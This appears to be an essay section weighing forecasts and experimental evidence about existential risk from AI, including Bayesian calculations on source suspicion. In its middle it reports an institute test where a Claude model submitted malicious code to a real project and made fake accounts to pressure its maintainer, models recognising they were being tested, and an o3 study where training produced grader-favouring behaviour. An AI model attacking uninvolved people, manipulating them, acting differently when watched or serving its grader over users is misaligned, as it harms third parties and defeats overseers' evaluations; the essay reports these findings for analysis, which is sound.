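People with good general forecasting records might seem a more neutral source. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

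In a follow-up, 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on their disagreement. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12%. Their estimates were much closer for a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement was about how soon such an outcome might happen.

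The sceptics have underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the AI experts 8.6%. Both estimates were much too low, but the experts' was 3.7 times as high.

A reader who first trusted the two groups equally, and treated that ratio as evidence about which to believe, should now give the experts 79% of the weight. That would raise the reader's combined estimate of the chance of extinction only from 1.7% to 2.4%. This calculation assumes that people who expected faster progress are also better judges of danger. But when the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risk.

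Forecasters shortened their timelines again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that all the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. Before that, even the author with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

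Sentinel's change is the more informative of the two, because Sempere helped found the group and in 2023 gave only a 40% chance that Carlsmith's kind of system would be possible and affordable by 2070. Still, these are only revised forecasts, and they concern when powerful AI will arrive. Someone can accept all of these dates and still think the systems will be easy to control.

### Tests that replace reasoning with observation

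Some of the premises about control now rest partly on evidence from real AI systems. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

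This bears on Müller and Cannon's objection that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous might also reflect on its goals. Here a model could recognise the moral problem and attack anyway.

The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the institute says no harm resulted. The test therefore supports the claim that a highly capable system can work against people who never agreed to take part. It provides little evidence about whether such behaviour would grow to cause a trillion dollars of damage, let alone the permanent loss of human control.

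Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often produced text stating that they were being tested. Either better training or better detection of tests could reduce attacks, so the lower rate is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists, among the claims it matches to Carlsmith's, the claim that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use. Researchers can now look directly for signs of this ability.

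Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, worked with OpenAI on an experiment relevant to why AI systems' goals are hard to control. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favoured. This is a small, measured example of what Carlsmith worried about in 2021, that training on measurable behaviour could produce goals nobody chose.

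All of these organisations have interests. A government institute that studies AI risks and a research group that tests for them both look more necessary when they find something alarming. OpenAI might prefer not to publish faults in its own models, or it might want to seem candid by publishing them. Whether these interests matter depends on what conclusion a reader is trying to draw.

The institute's motives matter little in judging whether the Mythos attack took place, because Anthropic, which made the model and had an obvious reason to dispute the finding, instead called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". They matter more in judging how often models do such things. If an organisation runs 50 tests and reports only the worst result, that report can still establish that a model is capable of the behaviour, but readers need all 50 results to learn how common it is.

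### What suspicion does to the estimate

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI before hearing Carlsmith's argument. If its first two premises are treated as certain, the argument puts the chance at 10%. Here, "sound" means that this figure is about right. If the argument fails, the reader goes back to 2%.

Suppose also that the reader would catch half of all flaws, never rejects a sound argument, and finds nothing wrong with this one. A trusting reader might have thought it 80% likely to be sound before checking. A reader who has taken Sempere's and Thorstad's worries to heart might have said 40%. The calculation is the one that Ord and colleagues use for reports of tiny risks:

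P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × 10% + P(not sound) × 2%

| Reader | Sound before the check | Sound after the check | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the source | 80% | 89% | 9.1% |
| Suspects the source | 40% | 57% | 6.6% |
| Rejects the argument completely | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Suspicion of the source removes about a third of the rise that the trusting reader accepts. But no amount of suspicion can take the estimate below 2%, because facts about the source only weaken the argument's support and aren't evidence against its conclusion.

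It also matters whether a flaw made the estimate too high or too low. If the argument fails because multiplying the stages made the estimate too low, as Soares thinks, the reader should end up with a probability above 10%.

The 2% is invented, and people will disagree about what number should replace it. A common starting point, which Carlsmith describes, is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so we should be careful about building something more intelligent than ourselves. He finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate, and chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas we can shape the systems we build. Others start from the fact that no technology has ended humanity so far. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because, as Tegmark and Bostrom noted about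 particle accelerators, nobody would be left to observe such a disaster.

Whatever the starting figure, a reader who wants to go below it needs evidence that AI is safe. One example would be training methods that kept working on systems more capable than their trainers.
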